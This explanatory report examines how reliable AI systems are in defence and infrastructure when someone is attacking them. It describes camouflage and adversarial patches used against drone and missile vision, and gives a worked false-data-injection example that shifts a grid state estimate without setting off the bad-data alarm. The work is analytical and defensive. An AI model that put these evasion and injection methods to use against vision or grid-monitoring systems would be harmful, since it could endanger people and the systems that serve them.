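# Reliability of AI systems in defence and critical infrastructure under attack, scarce resources and changing threats

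## What does reliability mean when someone is trying to make the system fail?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, guide drones and advise commanders. Operators of power, water and transport systems use it to monitor equipment, forecast demand, detect faults and suggest settings to control-room staff. In both cases, the AI has to work while somebody tries to stop it. Armies disguise vehicles to fool enemy cameras, and they jam the radio links that drones depend on. Criminals and hostile states break into utilities' networks. Engineers who judge how far to trust such a system draw on reliability engineering, computer security and machine learning, but specialists in these fields sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

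### What the AI does

Most of these systems rely on machine learning. Developers give a program, called the model, many examples and adjust it until its answers fit them, rather than writing out rules. In target recognition, a model trained on thousands of labelled photographs of armoured vehicles can label a new photograph. In drone guidance, the model finds the vehicle in each camera frame and the autopilot keeps the drone pointed at it, which matters most once jamming has cut the pilot's link. In decision support, software sifts sensor data and proposes targets or courses of action, and an officer decides. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the examples of Israel's reported use of AI for targeting in Gaza and the basic autonomy that reportedly guides drones in Ukraine.

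In infrastructure, AI connects to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with other US agencies and partners from six more countries, sorts the uses of AI by their distance from the machinery. Some controllers beside the equipment run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. One level up, models use data from the supervisory system to warn operators about early signs of a fault. At the level of the whole site, models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. Large language models are mostly used in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from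 the plant. A wrong output from a controller can reach a valve before anyone has read the alarm, whereas a poor maintenance forecast costs money over weeks.

### Reliability, robustness, resilience

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses nearly the same definition, taken from an international standard, but with "ability" in place of "probability". It is part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. A reliability figure applies only under the stated conditions. A pump that lasts 10,000 hours on clean water may seize within a week on sandy water, but the 10,000-hour figure is still correct for clean water.

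Robustness means keeping acceptable performance when inputs or conditions change in a specified way. Official definitions differ on how much change a system must withstand. NIST asks for a steady level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) sets a stricter standard. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines robustness as the ability to "avoid unacceptably poor performance regardless of inputs or mission context", and specifies that this refers to worst-case performance rather than average or peak. Taken literally, no camera system could meet that standard, because a mission could involve a target the camera cannot see, such as a tank under a tarpaulin in a barn. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues,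 2026) gives a definition that is easier to test against, in which a system is robust if it maintains specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. To apply it, someone has to specify which behaviour is acceptable and which changes are relevant.

Resilience is the ability to absorb a failure or attack, keep essential functions going and recover. It does not require reliability or robustness. If a fault-detection model fails and the operators run the plant by hand until they have restored the model, the plant was resilient even though the model was neither reliable nor robust.

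Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained or tested on. The standard example, also given in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), is a network trained on clean, sunny-day images that performs poorly in rain. The surroundings can change, as with a familiar tank in fog, or the objects themselves can, as with a type of tank that was not in the training images. When the shift builds up slowly, engineers call it drift. CISA and its partners warn that a model used in an industrial plant can lose accuracy after a change to the production process, because the new data no longer resemble the old.

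A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions for which there is evidence that it works. Testers look for the edges of that range through test and evaluation (T&E), the collection and judgement of evidence about how a system behaves. If a bridge holds under 10 tonnes and under 20, an engineer can be confident that it will hold under 15. The Department of Defense explains on a web page about testing AI why this kind of inference fails for machine learning. Comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states works only if testers can describe its performance envelope well enough to interpolate between the points they tried and extrapolate past them. A small change in input can change a learned model's output chaotically, and testers have no underlying theory to predict where this will happen.

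### The average and the worst case

All of this would apply to an AI system that nobody was attacking. An opponent adds something else, and a little notation makes it visible. Let *c* stand for a condition the system may meet (a kind of weather, a paint scheme, a faulty sensor), let *p(c)* be how often that condition occurs, and let *L(c)* be the loss under it. Loss here can simply be the error rate, or it can weigh errors by their cost. Ordinary reliability figures average over conditions that arise by chance:

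average loss = Σ *p(c)* × *L(c)*, summed over all conditions

An opponent does not draw conditions at random. Out of everything within reach, the opponent picks the condition that hurts most:

worst-case loss = max *L(c)*, over all conditions *c* in a permitted set *S*

The second formula no longer includes the frequencies *p(c)*, because how rare a condition was in the test data does not matter once an attacker can cause it on purpose.

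A hypothetical detector of military vehicles misses 1% of ordinary vehicles and 60% of vehicles in unusual paint. Ordinary vehicles appear in 98% of its test images and unusually painted ones in the other 2%, so its average miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 2.2%, which looks good. If the opponent then gives every vehicle unusual paint, the miss rate rises to 60%, even though the detector has not changed and the test was conducted honestly. Field evidence is needed to show how well real camouflage works against real detectors, but the mechanism is not purely hypothetical. The Department of Defense has a glossary entry for appliqués and camouflage that confound a trained image model but do not confuse a human eye.

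The average can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. Suppose a second detector misses 3% of ordinary vehicles and 10% of painted ones.

| | Ordinary vehicles | Painted vehicles | Average on the test set | Every vehicle painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 1% | 60% | 2.2% | 60% |
| Second detector | 3% | 10% | 3.1% | 10% |

The first detector does better on the test set, but it loses that advantage once the opponent paints about 4% of the vehicles. Cutting its miss rate on ordinary vehicles from 1% to 0.1% would not help much, because that lowers its average miss rate to 1.3% but leaves its worst-case miss rate at 60%.

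The maximum may be too pessimistic for a single engagement. Paint takes time and money, and some units will not bother, so it may be sensible for a planner to estimate the share of painted vehicles and go back to averaging. But that share depends on how vulnerable the detector is to paint. If paint works, more vehicles will carry it next month, so the estimate will be wrong in exactly the cases where it matters.

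Having a spare, the usual remedy for chance failures, also helps less under attack. If two drones each miss 1% of ordinary vehicles, and their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in 10,000 times. If each misses 60% of painted vehicles, both would miss the same one 36% of the time, even if their misses were independent. Independence is unlikely, because two drones that run the same model have the same blind spot, so the joint miss rate is between 36% and 60%, and probably closer to 60%.

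### Who decides what the opponent may do

Security engineers define the permitted set *S* using a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Every system fails if *S* includes everything imaginable, while an empty *S* reduces the worst case to the ordinary test.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information from it. Capabilities range from sending the model queries and reading its answers to controlling part of the training data or the source code. Knowledge ranges up to the "white-box" case, in which the attacker knows everything about the system. Attacks also differ by the stage at which they occur. Evasion alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output,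 and poisoning corrupts the data used to train a model. Painting the vehicles is evasion, and the attacker may only need to know which vehicles tend to survive. NIST's draft successor to the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), uses the same three criteria and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

In most real cases, some conditions, such as the weather, are due to chance, while the opponent chooses others, such as the paint. Researchers therefore often use a mixed measure, in which they look for the most damaging alteration within *S* for each test scene and then average those worst results over all scenes.

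Results of this kind depend heavily on the size of *S*. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an attempt to prove, for 100 images that a classifier had labelled correctly, that no distortion up to a set limit could change the label. For shear, which slants the picture, the proof succeeded on 76 images at a limit of 0.1 and on 4 at a limit of 0.2. Some of the other 96 may be unproven only because the procedure reached its 20-minute time limit. Even so, a claim that a classifier is "robust to shear" means very little unless it states the limit on shear.

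That experiment used proof, which sets an upper bound on the damage within *S*. Testers more often search for damaging alterations, which gives only a lower bound, because a later search may find something worse. Upper bounds are rare. As NIST points out, widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs of the kind cryptographers can sometimes give, and developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

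### One kind of change at a time

Owotogbe and colleagues base their account of auditing on the principle that robustness is specific to a condition, so evidence under one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. They separate adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attack, from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns noise, blur, worn sensors and distribution shift. Before anyone can judge the evidence, they argue, someone must state an explicit robustness claim that names the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy under a stated severity of random noise. Blur, fog and changes of light would each need a separate test.

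The paper draws on a review of 74 earlier studies and a survey in which 128 practitioners rated 43 requirements for a robustness audit. They agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of the ratings, which is good evidence that specialists find the requirements sensible. Nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits, so it is still unknown whether audits built on them catch more failures.

Experiments support the underlying point. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found success rates of 63.8–98.5% under normal conditions, 33.9–71.2% under static shifts and 35.3–81.8% under runtime shifts, which occur during the run. The ranking of models also changed. FastWAM did better than π0.5 under normal conditions (97.8% to 93.3%) but worse under runtime shifts (70.1% to 73.8%), much like the two invented detectors above. Results under static shifts did not fully predict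 results under runtime shifts either. *RobustRLlib* (2026) tested controllers that learn by trial and reward, using 14 methods designed for robustness and 2 standard ones under 44 kinds of disturbance. The type of shift a method was designed for did not fully predict where it performed well. Neither study involved an attacker, and although one test may partly predict the result of another, that is a weak basis for trusting a weapon or a water plant.

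So testers need a separate checklist entry for each kind of pressure. A checklist for responsible AI (RAI), Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, lists natural and adversarial perturbations, attack, drift or poisoning, and human error or misuse. It also calls for testers to examine the sensors, data, model and environment both separately and together. Examining them together is easy to skip, but failures can come from how components interact, even when no single part is at fault.

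### Tying the evidence to a claim

Engineers in safety-critical industries use an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is fit for a stated use. *Systems and software engineering* (2022), a joint ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, requires the argument to be convincing and sound, the evidence to be tangible, and the whole case to hold in a given context.

For the vehicle detector, the claim might be that it misses at most 5% of vehicles in summer daylight when an opponent can repaint vehicles but cannot alter the training data. The evidence would be test results, records of where the images came from, and perhaps a report from a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The argument would explain why the evidence supports the claim, for instance why the paint schemes in the test are as hard for the detector as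 any the opponent could produce.

The standard lists three places where doubt can arise: the step from evidence to claim, the relevance of the assumed context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence. This list helps locate the error in the 2.2% figure. The evidence was sound, since the detector did miss 2.2% of the test images, but the figure depended on an unwritten assumption about context, that one vehicle in fifty would carry unusual paint. An assurance case forces someone to write that assumption down, so a reviewer can ask who controls the paint. The standard also requires developers to maintain the case as the system, its use and its environment change. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise want a new assessment whenever data, users, attacks, models or deployment conditions change.

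### Three pressures

In defence and infrastructure, such a case faces three pressures: opponents adapt to the system; computing power, links and data run short; and the threat changes after testing ends. In the field, these pressures make one another worse. For example, when jamming cuts a drone's link, the drone may fall back on a smaller model that fits its onboard computer. Testers who examined only the large model may have missed the small one's weaknesses. An opponent can then find a paint scheme that exploits them, and the images needed for retraining stay on the drone because the link is down. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in a related field, radio systems that use learned models to transmit the meaning of a message instead of every bit. It found that researchers had designed defences mainly for standalone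 models and had rarely allowed for changing, resource-limited conditions of use. The paper therefore treats the operating envelope as a trade-off among robustness, fidelity, delay and energy. A defence can widen the envelope by making the system more robust, but it can also shrink it by draining the battery or slowing the answer.

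## How do opponents defeat machine vision on the battlefield, and does it work outside the laboratory?

Since 2023, Russian forces have been changing the look of their aircraft and trucks, probably to confuse the image-recognition software in Ukrainian missiles and drones. Photographs clearly show the changes, but their effectiveness is much harder to judge because neither army publishes the results. Researchers have printed computer-designed patterns and photographed them on vehicles, with conflicting results.

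### Tyres, stripes and decoys

Satellite images from August 2023 show Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings and fuselage. Later pictures showed tyres on other aircraft, including a Su-34 strike jet. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles. Ukraine had begun using missiles that compare the picture from an infrared camera with stored images of the target, and tyres could disrupt the match. Some observers instead took the tyres for makeshift armour against drones.

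In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a talk about AI. With tyres on the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The quoted remarks describe how such software behaves and do not mention a missile missing its target, so they are better evidence about the models than about Russia's motive, which The War Zone took them to confirm.

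Russian trucks with "dazzle" paint appeared at the end of May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over most of the vehicle, including the wheels. The paint is named after the First World War camouflage that made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. By then, Ukraine was sending AI-assisted drones, including the US-made Hornet, against supply trucks far behind the front. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, quotes a Russian blogger who said the paint was meant to counter the Hornet. Western specialists also think the paint is meant for machines, since it makes a truck more conspicuous to people.

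It is unknown whether the paint works. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment and said the stripes would not stop his regiment from burning the trucks. A Russian blogger also doubted that they would affect modern algorithms. Neither offered figures, and the reports from June and July 2026 do not compare the shares of striped and plain trucks that the same drones detected on the same roads. Kolesnyk may be right even if the stripes confuse software, because a human pilot can easily see a striped truck.

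The Ukrainian response described so far is to update the software. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* cites a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology platform, as saying that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and Ukrainian developers keep adapting. The AI experts in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. Newdick points out that the stripes could even make trucks easier to find, because developers could train a drone to look for them and nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. But Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, warned in the France 24 report that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

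Decoys are meant to cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Russia has painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a submarine outline with a fake conning tower has appeared at a naval base. The War Zone infers that they are meant to draw missiles away from real targets, but again there is no public count of how many they drew. There is better evidence that Ukraine's fake rocket launchers and radars work, though on people rather than machine vision. According to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*, an article from early 2024, they routinely tricked Russian drone operators and artillery officers into wasting ammunition. AI-guided drones had made no measurable impact on either side after more than four months at the front, and the "target locked" message had vanished from videos of Russia's Lancet drones, perhaps because the manufacturer had withdrawn the feature.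 Because so little machine vision was in use, there is still little field evidence on deceiving it.

### Why a pattern can fool a detector

An image detector scores how likely each region of a picture is to contain an object (some designs call this the objectness score) and reports an object if the score passes a threshold. During training, it learns to use any regularity that separates trucks from their background in the training images. Texture, colour and the shadow on the road can serve as well as the truck's shape. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, one of the experts Euromaidan Press cites, notes that Russian vehicles tend to share camouflage schemes and markings, which become part of what the model learns. A model trained only on dark green trucks may therefore give a low score to a striped truck that a person would recognise.

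In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", which means it creates distribution shift on purpose. The laboratory's later note, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), describes the underlying weakness, a model's dependence on very specific features, as "brittleness". Painting a vehicle is a gamble, because an unfamiliar pattern may lower the model's score, leave it unchanged or raise it.

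An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that a computer has designed to make a particular model fail. The model's score depends on every pixel, so someone with a copy of the model can replace much of the guesswork with calculation. They work out how a small change to each pixel would move the score, then change thousands of pixels together so that the small effects add up. A person ignores a meaningless coloured print lying on a car, but the model has no separate step for discarding irrelevant parts of a picture, so the print affects the score along with everything else.

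A pattern designed for one photograph tends to fail on the next, because the camera has moved or the sun has gone in. Designers therefore test each candidate against many simulated views and keep the one that does best on average. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, set out this standard objective for camouflage on cars. In slightly simplified form it is:

best patch = the *P* that minimises Σ *p(c)* × *s(P, c)*, summed over all conditions

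As before, *p(c)* is the frequency of condition *c*, which here means a combination of angle, distance and lighting. The new term, *s(P, c)*, is the detector's score for a vehicle carrying patch *P* under that condition.

This kind of average can mislead the attacker just as it misled the buyer of the vehicle detector, because a patch with a low average can still fail completely from certain angles. Lou and colleagues attribute much of the disappointing performance of earlier camouflage to this and to simulators that model light and materials too crudely. Their method searches for the conditions in which a pattern fails and improves the pattern for those conditions. In physical tests it cut detection accuracy by about 6% more than the best rival method, so it reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

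### From the screen to the street

The position of the patch also matters. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares a patch on a car's roof, three strips around the car, and two strips along its sides. It assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters, and the detector is YOLOv3, a design from 2018. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on how well these patches work against this one model than to a prediction of how well they would work against a newer system that the attacker has never examined.

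In the digital test, they pasted patches into aerial pictures of a side street. Their main measure was the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), which is the fraction by which a detected car's objectness score fell after the patch was added, averaged over all detected cars. They also reported mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy measure that rises when more cars are found and falls with false alarms. Without any patch, mAP was 56.2%. As a control, they pasted in random, unoptimised patches.

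Outdoors, the scene changes from frame to frame, so exact before-and-after pairs are not available. The physical test instead uses the objectness score ratio (OSR), the average objectness score over frames with the printed patch divided by the average over frames without it. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and 0 means the score fell to zero. The footage consists of 7,351 frames covering three cars, filmed from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres.

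| Placement | mAP, random patch | mAP, optimised patch | AORR, random patch | AORR, optimised patch | OSR, printed patch, side street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 29.1% | 72.6% | 0.197–0.343 |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 20.7% | 85.5% | 0.429–0.748 |
| Two strips at the sides | 39.7% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 67.4% | not reported |

The three strips had the highest AORR on the screen, at 85.51%, but in print they did worse than the roof patch. According to Woo and Lee, this is because strips on the ground depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. The roof patch's results fit this explanation. It cut scores by 73% on the screen and by 66–80% in the street, so printing weakened it little or not at all. It was less dependable in the car park, where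 the ratios were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746.

A lower ratio does not always mean a missed car. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5. At a ratio of 0.343 the score drops to 0.31 and the detector misses the car, but at 0.746 the score drops only to 0.67 and the detector still reports it.

The reversal between the screen and street results also depends on the measure. By mAP, which is closer to what a user of the detector cares about, the roof patch was already the strongest on the screen. The choice of measure also affects the paper's conclusion that simulating bad weather when designing a patch does not help the attacker. The weather-trained patches had lower AORR, which supports that conclusion, but they also left the detector with lower mAP at every placement, which counts against it.

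The random-patch results in the table are the most relevant to tyres and house paint. A random patch on the roof cut mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, and an optimised patch cut it to 6.0%, so optimisation accounts for 14 of the 50 percentage points lost. Measured by AORR, it accounts for more than half of the effect. By either measure, much of the effect came from having any patch on the roof. The physical test did not include a printed random patch, so it cannot show how much of the outdoor effect came from the design.

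### Twenty-one photographs without a miss

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) subtracts this effect from all its main results. It compares each optimised decal with a control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same size on the same vehicles. Net success is the share of vehicles that a model loses with the decal minus the share it loses with the control. If both shares are 5%, the decal's net success is zero.

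Most of the work took place in a simulator that renders a city from the air. The researchers designed decals using seven vehicles and tested them on 2,534 views of three others, with eleven models. They had full access to two of the models during design, and used the other nine to test whether a decal also works on models it was not designed for. They mainly compared two decals that differed only in colour. One used colours measured from a real printer, and the other used an evenly spaced digital palette. Restricting the decal to printable colours made it stronger against three of the six models that label every pixel with one of a fixed set of classes. It made the decal weaker against one model that takes a text description of what to look for, and against two of the four detectors.

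Neither decal had much effect on the detectors. They lost 2.9–6.8% of vehicles under the optimised decals and 1.1–4.9% under the plain marking, which served as the control. Net success, the difference between the two, never exceeded 2.6 percentage points. Depending on the detector, the plain marking accounted for between a third and nine-tenths of the raw figure for the optimised decals. The raw figure alone would therefore overstate the effect of the optimised design, because it includes failures that a plain marking also causes.

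The pixel-labelling models were easier to fool, but the measured effect depends on the control. One of them, SegFormer-B0, lost 12.7% of vehicles under the printable decal, 0.1% under the cargo marking and 8.2% under a plain grey square of the same size. The decal's net effect is therefore 12.6 percentage points against the cargo marking but 4.5 against the square.

The decal's effect fell quickly with distance. In views from almost directly overhead, SegFormer-B0 lost 69% of vehicles at 19–30 metres but 3.6% at 50–63 metres, where each pixel covers more of the decal and the fine detail averages out. Decals are also less effective when they have to work on more than one view. Across 24 overhead views, decals tuned to a single view succeeded every time, while one general-purpose decal succeeded on 42%. Pictures of vehicles hidden by a decal are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how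 many views the decal had to work on.

For the physical test, the team printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each pose with and without it. They scaled the camera distance so that the models appeared as large as real vehicles seen from the air. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched the simulated range of heights. In all 21, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal. The decal succeeded only once in the session, in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range.

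The decal failed in all 21 test pairs, but its true success rate could be as high as 13.3% (the upper bound at 95% confidence), because at that rate 21 straight failures would still happen by chance one time in twenty. The simulator had predicted 12.1% for near-overhead views, which is within that bound. The test therefore detected no transfer to the physical world but cannot rule out that the decal works as well in print as in simulation. The true bound is probably looser, because the calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent when they come from only seven camera poses. With seven independent trials, the bound would be about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that about a hundred usable pairs would settle the question for models of this kind, and they make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

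### An older disagreement

Physical tests had already produced conflicting results in 2022. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Du and colleagues put patches on and near real cars and found that the attack still worked in overhead images. Hartnett and colleagues also printed patches, but concluded that physical attacks were much harder than earlier work had implied and that the real threat might be lower. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as independent support for this sceptical view, because they too found a gap between digital and physical results.

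That support is doubtful. The roof patch in Woo and Lee's figures shows hardly any gap in the side street. The caption to their physical results cites Du and colleagues, so the outdoor measurements may come from the 2022 experiment. If they do, the same footage is being used as evidence both that patches transfer and that they do not.

The conflicting results could both be correct, because the tests differed in several ways. Woo and Lee report a drop in score for a large patch on the roof of a real car, using a detector that the attacker knows completely. Shrestha and colleagues report lost detections for a decal in the cargo bed of a toy truck, using a design that had to work against two models at once. Neither team tested the same printed patch against several detectors with full-size vehicles and a printed control. On present evidence, a printed patch can weaken a known detector viewing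 from a few tens of metres up, but the evidence that it would hide a truck from an enemy's unknown detector is much weaker.

### Paint is cheaper than optimisation

Crude changes to a vehicle's appearance probably matter more in the field for now than optimised patches. They need no copy of the enemy's model, and a unit can make them with the materials at hand. Stripes cover every side of the truck, and coarse patterns should survive distance better than the fine detail of a patch. The controls support this, since random patches, grey squares and plain markings all caused failures without any optimisation. The model that takes text descriptions missed about a third of the vehicles it would otherwise have found when they carried only the ordinary cargo marking.

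Even so, nobody has shown that stripes hide trucks, and crude changes can backfire. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulator, SegFormer-B0 had trouble with the featureless roof of a box truck, and a grey square on that roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of views. Optimised patches could become more useful if an army captured a drone and extracted its model, because the army would then have the full knowledge of the model that Woo and Lee assume. SABER, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is meant to try attacks on AI systems in realistic military settings.

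Testing a detector only against optimised patches is not enough. Russian vehicles in Ukraine carry cages, nets, spikes and logs. Crews fitted these as protection against drones and other weapons, but they also change a vehicle's outline, so a detector may face a large distribution shift even though nobody designed them to fool it. Vehicles with these additions are easy to photograph and belong in the test set.

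### Looking for heat as well

The obvious way to counter paint is with a thermal camera, which forms its picture from heat, because a warm engine stays warm under stripes. According to a Defense Express report summarised by UNITED24 Media, paint would not affect thermal sensors at all. Newdick is more careful and expects infrared to have less trouble with the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of the London defence institute RUSI, in comments reproduced in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), adds that the effect depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature. None of these expert judgements comes with test results.

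If The War Zone is right, the tyres were put on the wings to confuse missiles with infrared seekers. An object on a wing can change the aircraft's outline in infrared as well as in visible light, so a thermal camera works well against paint but not against everything a crew might put on a vehicle.

A drone with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera will miss fewer hidden vehicles if it reports a target when either camera detects one, but it will be fooled by fewer decoys if both must agree. In an invented example, the ordinary camera misses 60% of striped trucks and the thermal camera misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the drone misses 6% of the trucks when either camera is enough and 64% when both must agree, which is worse than using the ordinary camera alone. Suppose an outline painted on tarmac fools the ordinary camera 50% of the time and the thermal camera 2% of the time.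 The drone is then fooled 51% of the time if either camera is enough, but only 1% of the time if both must agree. Decoy makers can respond by adding heat. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone and that a decoy has to imitate an aircraft's signature and its pattern of activity.

A human operator can help correct both errors, but only for objects that reach the screen. Brave1's spokesperson told Radio Free Europe that a person always authorises a Ukrainian drone strike, and the Hornet lets its operator confirm or change a target picked by the onboard software. An operator can reject a painted outline or recognise a striped truck that the software has scored low. If the software is searching a long stretch of road by itself and never flags the truck, the operator cannot correct the miss. Newdick thinks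 the paint is most likely to work during this search phase, before anyone is looking.

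## How can attackers mislead the AI that monitors and controls infrastructure?

Control-room operators rarely see the pumps and power lines they run. They depend on meters and on software that combines the readings into an account of the whole system. An attacker who can alter the readings can mislead the operators and any AI tool that uses the same data, without tampering with the tool. Researchers have shown this repeatedly in simulations and on small test plants, but there is little public evidence of anyone doing it to an AI system in a working utility.

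### How a control room knows the state of a grid

Meters across a power grid report quantities such as the power flowing through a line, and a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings. The readings are noisy and some meters fail. Operators also need quantities that the meters may not report, such as the voltage angle at each substation, which determines how power flows between substations. State estimation calculates the values of these quantities, together called the state, that best fit all the readings. Operators use the estimate to work out what would happen if a line or generator failed.

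A grid has more meters than unknown quantities, so the readings can contradict one another. The software calculates what each meter should show if the estimate is right and subtracts that from the actual reading to get the residual. If the residuals taken together exceed a threshold, which engineers set from the normal noise of the meters, the software reports bad data. A single broken meter usually stands out because its reading doesn't fit the others.

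Although none of this involves machine learning, learned attack detectors and grid-control agents use the same readings or the estimate as inputs, so an error that passes the check reaches them too.

### An error that fits

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can shift the estimate without changing the residuals at all. They used a common simplified model of a grid:

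z = Hx + e

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the state and *e* is the noise. *H* is a table of numbers that describes how each meter responds to each part of the state, and it depends on the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. Suppose the attacker adds a list of errors *a* to the readings and chooses them so that *a* = *Hc* for some shift *c*. The control centre then receives

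z + a = H(x + c) + e

Untampered meters would give these same readings if the true state were *x* + *c*, so the estimate moves by *c* and the residuals do not change.

An invented example with one unknown and three meters shows the effect. The true state *x* is 10, and the meters measure *x*, 2*x* and 2*x*, so *H* = (1, 2, 2). Noise makes them read 10.2, 19.9 and 20.0. If the software gives the meters equal weight, the best-fitting estimate is (1 × 10.2 + 2 × 19.9 + 2 × 20.0) ÷ (1 + 4 + 4) = 10. The software raises an alarm if the size of the residuals, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, exceeds 0.5.

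| | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 10.2, 19.9, 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.22 | No |
| Attacker adds 3 to the first meter | 13.2, 19.9, 20.0 | 10.3 | 2.9, −0.8, −0.7 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Attacker adds 3, 6 and 6 | 13.2, 25.9, 26.0 | 13.0 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.22 | No |

Suppose the operator protects the third meter so that nobody can alter its reading. The error on that meter, which has to equal 2*c*, must then be zero, so *c* is zero and the attack is impossible. One protected meter is enough here because any one of the three determines the whole state.

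Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that in a grid with *m* meters and *n* unknowns, an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct an undetectable error. The operator therefore has to protect at least *n* meters, and their readings alone must determine the entire state. Otherwise, some part of the state remains open to attack. An attacker who wants to shift only one quantity may need only a few meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, altering 10 was enough in most cases.

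The attacker needs the current version of *H*, which changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance or equipment fails, and normally only the control centre has it. The attacker also has to alter readings inside guarded substations or on their way to the control centre. Liu and colleagues regarded both as hard, and added that experienced operators might notice something odd.

Their model was also a simplification, because real power flows are not linear. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a simulated grid with the full nonlinear equations. An attacker with exact knowledge shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees, and the statistic that should have revealed the attack averaged 43.6 both with and without it. But attacks designed on the simplified model escaped the nonlinear check only as the attacker's knowledge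 of the layout approached 50–100%. On the simplified model, attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that were inconsistent with each other.

Keeping a grid's layout secret may protect it less than expected. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack that uses past measurements to learn how a grid's readings depend on one another. Against ten machine-learning detectors and the conventional checks, it averaged 18.69% on a score that combines stealth with physical impact, compared with 5.61% for the best rival attack. The score is useful for ranking attacks, but it does not measure the chance of success on a real grid.

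### Training a detector to find false grid data

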